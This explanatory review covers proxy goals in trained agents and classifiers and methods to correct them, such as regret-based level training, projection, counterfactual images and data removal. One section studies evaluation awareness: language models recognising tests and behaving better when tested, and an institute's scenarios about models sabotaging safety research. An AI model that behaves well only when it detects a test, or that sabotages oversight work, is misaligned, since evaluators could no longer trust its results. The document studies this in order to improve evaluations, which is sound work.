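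The usual way of choosing what to randomize is to match a feature's name to a setting, which fails when the feature has no name. The sensitivity calculation doesn't need a name. A designer can vary every listed setting while measuring the feature, and may find that one setting accounts for most of its variation. The designer is stuck only if the settings explain almost none of the variation, because then, unlike with the key display, no one knows which code to change.

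### A factor that belongs to the task

In the keys-and-chests mazes, an agent has to seek keys to some extent, because no chest opens without one. Removing the keys to break their link with reward would produce levels in which no behaviour earns anything. In CoinRun, the training algorithm discounts the reward by 0.1% for every step the agent takes, so training partly rewards haste. Randomizing the discount would change the objective, and haste would still be useful to whatever extent the new objective rewarded it.

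Designers can recognize such a factor by working out the best attainable reward, and the behaviour that earns it, at each value of the factor. The factor belongs to the task if removing it removes the reward, or if changing it changes which behaviour the designers want. Randomizing it would train the agent on a different problem.

An agent can pursue something the task needs beyond the point where it is useful. Koch and colleagues trained their agent on mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was sensible. On mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. "Collect every key" is therefore a proxy, and varying the ratio of keys to chests distinguishes it from the goal.

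### No parameter of its own, or no separation from reward

A proxy has no parameter of its own when no setting changes it alone. It is inseparable from reward when, in every level the generator can produce, pursuing it well is also the best way to earn the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels non-distinguishing. Randomization fails completely only when the proxy is inseparable, and rewriting the generator to produce other kinds of levels can fix that.

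| | Pursuing the proxy earns full reward in every level | Some levels make it earn less |
|---|---|---|
| **The proxy's object has settings** | Dish with settings for colour and shape, always under the cheese | Dish with a setting for its distance from the cheese |
| **The proxy has no setting** | "Move right" when the coin is always at the end | "Move right" when the coin's position varies |

No environment parameter varies "move right" directly, but moving the coin can reveal that an agent has learned it. This doesn't work in every level, because the agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested missed only about 41% of the moved coins. If misses were as common in Koch and colleagues' levels, moving the coin in 2% of training levels made the proxy cause a miss in only about 0.8% of all training levels.

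A designer who finds no environment parameter that varies the proxy should therefore check whether they can vary what the reward depends on, such as the coin. This fails when the proxy is part of what earns the reward, and it is much harder in text environments.

### Signals of being tested

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves well because a prompt looks like a test, that resemblance is a proxy, and good results may not carry over to deployment. The environment consists of the prompt, the tools and the simulated user, so almost any wording could be a parameter.

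*EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures only the ability to recognize a test, which it distinguishes from the propensity to consider the possibility and act on it. It cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts on which frontier models reached an AUROC of up to 0.83, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of ordinary use, so 0.5 is chance.

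The signal can also be read from the network's activations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the wording suggested a user or an evaluator. At the best layer, this direction separated benchmark prompts from real user requests with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six open models they studied. On prompts from an honesty benchmark, a judging model found no sign of the models mentioning a test in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, so reading only the answers would miss most of the signal. The strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would mention being tested. The correlations were below 0.19, close to those for random directions. Adding the direction to the activations made three of the four models given this intervention mention being tested more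 often, and the fourth responded irregularly.

#### Which cues produce the signal

The cues that models use to recognize a test seem to depend on the model. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain their answers. Models with fewer than 5 billion parameters cited the format or artificial-looking details over 90% of the time. Models with around 12 billion did so about 60% of the time, and most of their other explanations cited remembered benchmarks or reasoned about the prompt's purpose. Such explanations may not match the model's computation, so they also applied integrated gradients to two models. The most influential 5% of words and word fragments accounted for about 70% of the attribution in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one. A short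 list of triggers would therefore cover less of what the larger model uses.

A probe can detect mostly format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on benchmark questions and casual user requests, then rewrote the user requests as multiple-choice questions and structured problems. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. Making the requests more formal without changing their layout had almost no effect. When the training data included both formats for both benchmark questions and user requests, the error fell to 7.2%. However, this second probe was tested on texts from the same collections it was trained on, so it may have partly learned to recognize the collections. The study used one model.

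*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the same crossing of format and context to test what models answer when asked. The best AUROC was 0.622, compared with 0.714 on ordinary transcripts, and one model that had scored 0.676 fell to 0.508. A small pilot also compared a probe's direction with the features of a sparse autoencoder. No single feature closely matched the probe's direction (the highest cosine similarity was 0.20), so a designer would not find one "being tested" feature there. The features that differed most between tests and ordinary use mostly seemed to concern formatting.

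#### Attempts to vary the cues

Changing the prompt removes part of the signal. When Singh and Chaudhary had a language model edit out the words that promoted a "test" classification, an average of 48% of 200 prompts flipped to "real use". Counteracting the internal direction flipped 27%, and doing both flipped 71%. Editing alone flipped 54% of prompts for the three smallest models and about 43% for the three larger ones. These figures measure how a model classifies a prompt, and are weak evidence about whether it would then treat the task differently.

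In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025), a language model writes seven versions of a test prompt in the style of everyday use. A probe from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) then selects the one that looks least like a test. If the probe mainly tracks layout, as Devbunova's first probe did, the method will favour prompts with a different layout and may leave other cues in place.

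Nayan and colleagues found that even neutral paraphrases made 13 of 36 models significantly less accurate at recognizing tests. But a probe trained on the original prompts still separated the rewritten ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, so the rewriting had changed the models' answers without removing the internal difference that the probe detects.

That difference may reflect surface form rather than testing. Noël (2026) notes in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* that the same dataset contrasts synthetic multiple-choice questions with real user requests. Noël found that surface form alone largely separates the two, and that a direction with no information about evaluation achieves a substantial fraction of the published scores.

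Noël's main experiment shows why the triggers are hard to list. He combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and kept the task text identical. Directions built from the same pair of wordings on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.37. About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all the wordings. Randomizing over any short list of phrases would therefore cover those phrases and an unknown share of the others. This comparison of directions covered ten small open models with at most 7 billion parameters, and Noël makes no claim about whether models represent being tested at all.

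The effect of a cue on behaviour is also hard to predict from its meaning. Nayan and colleagues found an average compliance rate of 18.0% with harmful requests across 35 models. Adding that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%, and adding that a grader would assess the answer lowered it to 13.2%, although the two cues have opposite meanings. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compared notes placed before identical prompts in six languages. Compared with a note suggesting deployment, a note openly announcing a scored safety evaluation had about three and a half times as large an effect on harmful prompts as on harmless ones.

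#### Environment cues and task cues

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, separates cues from the environment, such as unconvincing tool outputs, from cues in the task itself. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), its researchers built a simulated coding assistant modelled closely on a real one, ran tasks summarized from real use through it, and asked models to pick out the simulated transcripts. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. This suggests that making the environment more realistic removed many of its cues.

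The same models could still recognize the institute's scenarios about sabotaging AI safety research, and they often cited the high stakes. Each scenario combined four settings: the purpose of the research, the method, whether the work might lead to the model's replacement, and whether the model worked alone. The models were less suspicious of routine research than of safety research, but the researchers saw no clear pattern across particular purposes or methods.

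Souly and colleagues think that suspicion caused by the task may be unavoidable, because many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes situations where models probably aren't yet deployed. Lowering the stakes would change what is being tested, so this cue is part of the task, as keys are in the mazes. Souly and colleagues add that the tests could still represent deployment if the same kinds of task occurred there, since the tasks would then cause similar suspicion in both.

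## Training against a proxy without a parameter for it

When no simulator setting separates a proxy from reward, designers can alter the training images, leave out part of the training data, or remove the feature from the network. They can also train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short, or have a program propose several goals that fit the same rewards. The last two methods don't require anyone to name the proxy beforehand.

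### Generating the missing images

If a proxy and the goal always agree in the data, one remedy is to create images in which they differ. A counterfactual image is a real image altered just enough to change a classifier's answer, so the alteration shows what the classifier relies on. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses such images to repair classifiers. Its method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, needs a trained classifier, the classifier's training images, an image generator and a teacher (a person or program that judges the altered images).

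1. For each training image, pick a wrong answer and have the generator alter the image until the classifier gives that answer.
2. Have the teacher decide whether the thing that the label describes has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, add the altered image to the training set with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier and repeat. Keep the version whose altered images the teacher accepts most often, because ordinary validation images may contain the same false correlation.

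Suppose a classifier has to recognize blond hair, and few of the men in its training images are blond. To make the classifier answer "not blond", the generator may turn a blond woman into a man without changing the hair. The teacher sees that the hair is still blond, and the image is added to the training set with the label "blond".

Bender and colleagues tested this on five image collections with known proxies. They grouped the images by the right answer and by whether the proxy is present, then averaged accuracy over the four groups. A classifier that follows only the proxy therefore scores about 50%.

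| Task | Proxy | No repair | Best other method | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling or serious face | Copyright tag in the corner | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer cells in tissue | Hospital that made the slide | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Growth stage of rat ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

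The follicles are the most natural case. Biologists tell the two stages apart by the layers of cells around the egg, but follicles in the later stage are also usually larger. Before the repair, the generator changed the classifier's answer by changing the follicle's size, but afterwards it had to change the cells.

The method also worked when the proxy accompanied the right answer in every training image, as in a maze where every piece of cheese lies on a dish. The information missing from the data came from the teacher. In most of the experiments, the teacher was another classifier trained on data without the false correlation, which a designer wouldn't normally have. Human judgements also improved the classifier, but a teacher that answered at random reduced it to chance. (The competing methods had an advantage of their own, because they received perfect labels for the proxy.)

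The choice of generator matters as much as the choice of teacher. Bender and colleagues tried three other generators, and each failed to improve the classifier on at least one of three collections. Delzer and Bender, who co-authored this method, also co-authored the comparison that found adding altered images to be the most consistent repair.

#### Editing one feature at a time

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, connect the altered images to a dictionary of features. A frozen, pretrained image model turns a picture into a vector $z$. A dictionary, which can be a sparse autoencoder, supplies a direction $v_k$ for each feature $k$ and reads off its strength $c_k$. The edit changes one strength:

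$$z' = z + (c'_k - c_k)\,v_k$$

The new strength $c'_k$ is the largest or smallest value found in a set of validation images, which keeps the edit within the range of the data. A second network then generates the image that corresponds to $z'$. Because this needs no search, it produced about 48 images per second on the squares, compared with about 0.02 for the generator that had worked best in 2025.

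The same edits can show which features in a dictionary a classifier uses. In one test, the researchers arranged the training images for a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats so that it could use jets of water as a shortcut. A calculation on the vectors alone predicted that changing the water-jet feature would flip the answer in 444 cases, and that changing a feature automatically named "hertfordshire" would flip it in 309. The researchers then produced the edited pictures, showed them to the real classifier, and checked that the intended feature had moved. Only 92 flips remained for the water jet and 4 for "hertfordshire". An effect in the activations may therefore vanish once the edit becomes a picture, which is a reason to be careful with steering tests.

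One classifier distinguished freight cars from passenger cars and had no planted shortcut. The feature with the strongest activations was "trains", which fits both classes. Ranking features by flips instead found rail tracks, a shortcut that the researchers believe to be new. The edited pictures also showed that "rail tracks" was too broad a label, because the feature responded to a view down a receding track, not to rails in general.

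The researchers then retrained each classifier on counterfactuals for the features that a teacher had marked as spurious. Average group accuracy rose from 95.5% to 98.1% for the boats and from 96.4% to 97.2% for the railway cars. On a task with crocodiles and lizards, where the background was the proxy, it rose from 57% to 64%. A teacher can also judge each feature once instead of judging every image. This made no real difference on the squares but reduced the improvement on faces by about a third, because the directions there were less cleanly separated.

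The edits were less precise on everyday photographs. Changing the "tracks" feature often rearranged the whole scene and sometimes left no railway car in it, so a teacher would have had trouble telling which change flipped the answer.

#### From classifiers to agents

Both papers tested only image classifiers, which learn from labeled pictures. An agent learns from what happens after each action, and a generated frame has no level behind it for the agent to act in. A designer could instead run the simulator and alter every frame that the agent sees, for example by painting a dish into an empty corner of the maze. The cheese would still earn the reward, so an agent that went to the painted dish would earn less. But the dish would have to stay in the same place from frame to frame, so the designer would in effect be writing the missing parameter as an image filter. Altering frames this way doesn't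 help with "move right", because that proxy isn't an object in the picture.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) train without a teacher in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*. Their program finds the image regions whose removal pushes a classifier towards a competing answer, fills them in with blurred or averaged colours, and trains the classifier on the result with the original label. They report gains of 5.70 percentage points on ordinary test images and 18.04 on one altered set. They want the classifier to use more of the evidence, so the program hides whatever the classifier depends on, whether or not it is a proxy, and in the cheese maze it might well blur out the cheese.

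### Leaving out data by feature

Designers can remove the data that teaches an unwanted behaviour instead of adding more. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* tried this on the robot policy π0.5, using a feature from a block-sparse featurizer. The feature is active when the robot recovers from a failed grasp.

1. The researchers labelled 81 moments of recovery and 25 successful grasps in recordings of the robot. The feature was active in 56 of the 81 and in none of the 25.
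2. They measured its strength throughout DROID, the collection of robot recordings used for fine-tuning, and flagged recovery in 4,866 of 74,604 episodes.
3. They fine-tuned the base model again, but set the training loss to zero for every 16-step movement that overlapped a flagged segment. This removed 1.38% of the training signal. The camera images and the rest of each episode stayed in place.
4. To test the new policy, they closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long the robot took to reopen it.

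| Data left out | Mean time to reopen | Undisturbed tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 s | 90% |
| Random segments | 4.34 s | 100% |
| Segments most similar to labelled recoveries | 3.45 s | 100% |
| Segments chosen by estimated influence on the policy | 5.74 s | 100% |
| Segments chosen by the feature | 12.93 s | 100% |

The feature thus found the relevant data better than the alternatives, and the policy still did its ordinary task. The abstract describes the behaviour as removed, but these times show only a delay, which is how the paper's conclusion describes it. The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. In the table, the time rises from 3.13 to 12.93 seconds over 15 trials, while in the text it rises from 1.89 to 14.25 seconds with five trials per method. The effect is large in both versions, but it was measured on few trials.

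The case study was recovery from failed grasps, a useful behaviour. It was probably easier to cut out of the data than a proxy would be, because it occurs in short segments, with a median length of 1.1 seconds. But a proxy is usually present in most of the rewarded data. For example, if every training level has the cheese on a dish, removing the moments when the dish feature is active removes every moment that leads to reward.

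Designers could keep all the data and give more weight to the exceptions, much as UNMASK balances groups of texts. If the dish and cheese are apart in 20 of 1,000 levels, each of those levels would need 49 times the weight of an ordinary level for the two kinds to count equally. A network could then memorize the 20 levels. Bender and colleagues found in 2026 that two standard reweighting methods helped the classifier of squares only a little when 98% of its training images followed the proxy. They measure improvement as Gain, which, judging by their accuracies, appears to be the share of the remaining error that a repair removes. The two methods had Gains of 20.8% and 2.0%, compared with 80.1% for counterfactual images.

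The robot policy also learned from a fixed set of recordings, while a reinforcement learning agent produces its own data. Designers could skip the updates from steps where the feature is active, but the agent would probably still learn the proxy from the steps before and after, which lead to the same reward.

### Removing the feature from the activations

A feature is a direction, so a designer can delete it with a projection. If $v$ is the feature's direction and $h$ is an activation vector, the projection is

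$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v\rVert^2}, \qquad Ph = h - \frac{v\cdot h}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

where $I$ leaves a vector unchanged. The formula measures how much of $h$ lies along $v$ and subtracts it. For example, projecting $v=(1,0)$ out of $h=(3,4)$ leaves $(0,4)$. Everything perpendicular to $v$ survives.

#### The buzzsaw edit

The 2020 CoinRun researchers built this projection into their agent's weights. They multiplied the weights of the layer after the one that locates objects by $P$, with $v$ set to the buzzsaw direction, so the later layer no longer received any signal along that direction. Because the direction was close to a single channel of the network, the edit was nearly the same as disconnecting that channel.

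Deaths from buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, compared with 32.20% when the buzzsaws were invisible. The edit caused about 39% of the increase that invisible buzzsaws caused, and the agent's other abilities didn't measurably change. Repeating the edit on further directions raised this share to around 50% at most before other abilities suffered, so the agent had other ways to detect buzzsaws.

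Buzzsaws are a hazard the agent should notice, and the researchers removed the feature to test their labels, not to improve the agent. For a designer who wants to remove a proxy, the comparison with the invisible object is the most useful part because it shows whether the network has lost the information or only one of its copies. This comparison requires a simulator that can hide the object.

#### Removal during training

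A designer can also apply the projection while the network is still learning. Concept ablation fine-tuning, a 2025 method for language models, projects chosen directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning, so that the model has to learn its task without them. Let $L$ be the training loss and let $h' = Ph$ be the activations after the projection. Because $P$ also acts on the gradient,

$$\nabla_h L = P\,\nabla_{h'} L$$

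the gradient has no component along $v$. Training therefore can't strengthen the deleted feature at that layer. But it can still strengthen any other direction that carries the same information, and as long as the proxy earns full reward, it has a reason to do so.

Bender and colleagues ran a small test of this problem in 2026. They projected the spurious direction out of a frozen image model, trained a new linear classifier on what remained, and compared it with one repaired using counterfactual images. On the squares, the Gain was 53.4% after projection and 84.7% with counterfactual images. On the faces, it was 22.6% and 70.6%, respectively. They attribute the difference to the image model spreading one concept over several directions, only one of which the projection removes.

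The result is consistent with the buzzsaw edit, but it comes from one random seed. The counterfactual method had 800 extra training images, so redundancy may not account for the whole gap. The image model was also frozen. An agent whose layers are all trained would have more freedom to rebuild the proxy, because it could create new copies as well as use existing ones.

Projection worked worst where the proxy was spread over the whole image. On the crocodiles and lizards, a projection method made the classifier worse (a Gain of −5.0%). A related method, which leaves the direction in place and penalizes the classifier's sensitivity to it, did better on the same images (10.7%) and was the best method for cancer cells in the 2025 comparison.

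Projecting out a direction can also remove information the agent needs. A sparse dictionary trained on the ordinary maze levels is likely to merge the dish and the cheese into one feature, so projecting that feature out would remove part of the network's information about the cheese. The designer would discover this when the agent could no longer find the cheese. If an agent favours moving right regardless of the picture, there may be no direction to remove.

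### Training on the levels with the most regret

The methods so far all depend on someone recognizing the proxy, in an image, in a recording or in a feature. Minimax regret training instead searches for levels in which the agent does much worse than it could. For a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ with true goal $R$, Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the regret as

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

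which is the best expected return on that level minus the return that the policy gets. Suppose reaching the cheese is worth 0.9, after a deduction for the time it takes, and the agent always goes to the dish. On a level with the cheese on the dish, the agent earns 0.9 and its regret is 0. On a level with the cheese elsewhere, it earns nothing and its regret is 0.9. On a level with the cheese walled in, nobody can earn anything, so the regret is 0 again.

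The method chooses levels by regret instead of lowest reward because a search for low reward would keep returning to impossible levels, such as the walled-in one, which teach the agent nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training for the worst-case reward can still produce an agent with the wrong goal when some levels offer little reward to any agent.

Training then becomes a contest. An adversary picks the distribution of levels $\Lambda$ that gives the current policy the most regret, and the policy learns to reduce it:

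$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\; G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

#### The two theorems

The first theorem covers ordinary training on a fixed distribution. As before, $\alpha$ is the share of training levels that distinguish the proxy from the goal, and training may stop within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Let $\beta$ be the share of distinguishing levels after deployment, and let $C$ be an amount that a policy pursuing the proxy can lose on each of them. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy counts as good enough in training, pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment, and falls short of the optimum there by more than $\beta C$. For example, with $\alpha = 0.01$, $\varepsilon = 0.02$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.5$, that policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.5 after deployment.

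By the second theorem, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for the true goal, whatever distribution of levels it meets in deployment. The theorem assumes that the policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy could play every level optimally, and the best possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any distribution the adversary could choose, including the deployment distribution. The proof doesn't use the proxy, so the guarantee holds even if nobody knows what the proxy is. If the agent sees only part of the level, the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret that no policy could avoid.

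#### How the methods approximate it

Real training has no perfect adversary, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two approximations in small grid mazes. Prioritized level replay generates random levels, estimates the agent's regret on each and keeps those with the highest estimates in a buffer for training. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the levels in its buffer and keeps the edited levels on which the agent does badly.

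Both require the best possible return on a level. The researchers tried estimating it from the highest return the agent had achieved there, and calculating it exactly with a program that solves the maze.

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the true goal when 1% of levels had the cheese away from the corner, while ordinary domain randomization needed 10%. When ACCEL computed regret from exact best returns, it learned the true goal in all three environments at every nonzero share of levels that distinguished the goal from the proxy, down to the lowest share tested, one in 100,000. The adversary found the few useful levels and replayed them far more often than the generator produced them.

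In Keys and Chests, most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. With so few chests, an agent rarely earned a high return by chance, so the program underestimated the return the agent could have earned. The estimated regret on those levels was therefore small, and the adversary did not select them. With these estimates, ACCEL did worse than ordinary domain randomization.

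#### The levels have to exist

This works only if the generator can produce levels that separate the proxy from the goal. When random generation produced no such levels, prioritized replay had none to replay. ACCEL still avoided the wrong goal, but only when the researchers let its edits create such levels, for example by moving the cheese. If a maze generator always drew the dish under the cheese and no edit could separate them, every dish-seeking agent would have a regret of 0.

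Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct on the unusual levels. If a designer rewarded the mouse for reaching the dish because the cheese is always there, the reward itself would contain the proxy, and the adversary would detect no regret.

The method therefore doesn't require designers to pick the one parameter that matters, but the simulator must be able to vary it. Someone who finds a suspicious feature in a pilot agent could use it to decide what the level editor should be able to change, and leave how often to make each change to the adversary.

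### Inferring several goals from the same rewards

Rewards in ordinary CoinRun levels fit more than one goal. ACE, a five-step program by Armstrong and colleagues, tries to list the possible goals and then choose between them.

1. An agent trains on ordinary levels, with the coin at the end, and records which situations earned the reward.
2. It explores 50 levels with the coin in a random place, moving mainly right, and saves the images from the first 50 time steps of each. It receives no reward there.
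3. ACE compares the new images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produces two reward functions. In the experiment, one corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person looks at an image that scores highly under each function and picks the intended one. Alternatively, the agent aims for the average of the two.
5. The agent trains for 100,000 further steps on levels with the coin moved, using the chosen function as its reward.

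The researchers then ran each agent on 50,000 new levels. The baseline is 55.50%, the share of these levels in which a policy that only moves right collects the coin.

| Agent | Levels in which it collected the coin | Above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% | |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, average of both goals | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE, goal chosen by a person | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

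The agent with the chosen goal also turned back for a coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall, so it was evidently seeking the coin.

The paper's title claims to solve the problem, but the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The paper includes no agent trained with the real reward on the same levels, so it is hard to know how many misses come from the wrong goal and how many from lack of skill. The test covers only one game. Armstrong works for a company, Aligned AI, so he and his colleagues have a commercial interest in the result. Because the algorithm is proprietary, other researchers can't easily examine the central step.

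ACE also relied on levels in which the coin had moved. It didn't need rewards from those levels, which could help after deployment, when an agent meets new situations without rewards. A simulator provides the reward automatically, however, so a designer who can generate those levels could train on them directly, as Koch and colleagues did.

In step 4, a person still chooses the goal, but this is easier than labelling a feature because they compare two images of what would count as success instead of working out what many top-activating examples have in common. If neither candidate goal had been the coin, neither choice would have helped.

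### What each method requires

| Method | What someone must recognize | What must generate new data | Access to the network | Cases that separate proxy and goal | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual images | Whether an altered image still deserves its label | An image generator | Its answers, and for some generators its gradients | The generator creates them | Image classifiers |
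| Leaving out data | Examples of the unwanted behaviour | Nothing | Activations | Needs rewarded data without the behaviour | A robot policy trained on recordings |
| Projection | The feature's direction | Nothing | Activations and weights | Not needed to apply it, but needed to check it | Image classifiers and a CoinRun agent |
| Minimax regret | Nothing | A level generator, preferably with an editor | Only the ability to train it | Rare ones are enough, with correct reward | Agents in grid mazes |
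| Concept extrapolation | The intended goal, from two images | New levels, without reward | Only the ability to train it | Needed, but without reward | A CoinRun agent |

The right method for a proxy depends on why it has no parameter. For the key display in the corner of the screen, a designer could edit the frames, because the display is always in the same place. If nobody can name the feature, a designer could try projection or leaving out data, since both work from the activations. But the designer can't test either method by making an object invisible without knowing which object to hide.

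For "move right", only regret training or concept extrapolation applies, and both need levels where the coin isn't at the end. When the factor is part of the task, as keys are, removing the feature would disable the agent. Regret training can keep the keys and teach the agent when to stop collecting them, as long as the best return on levels with few chests can be calculated.
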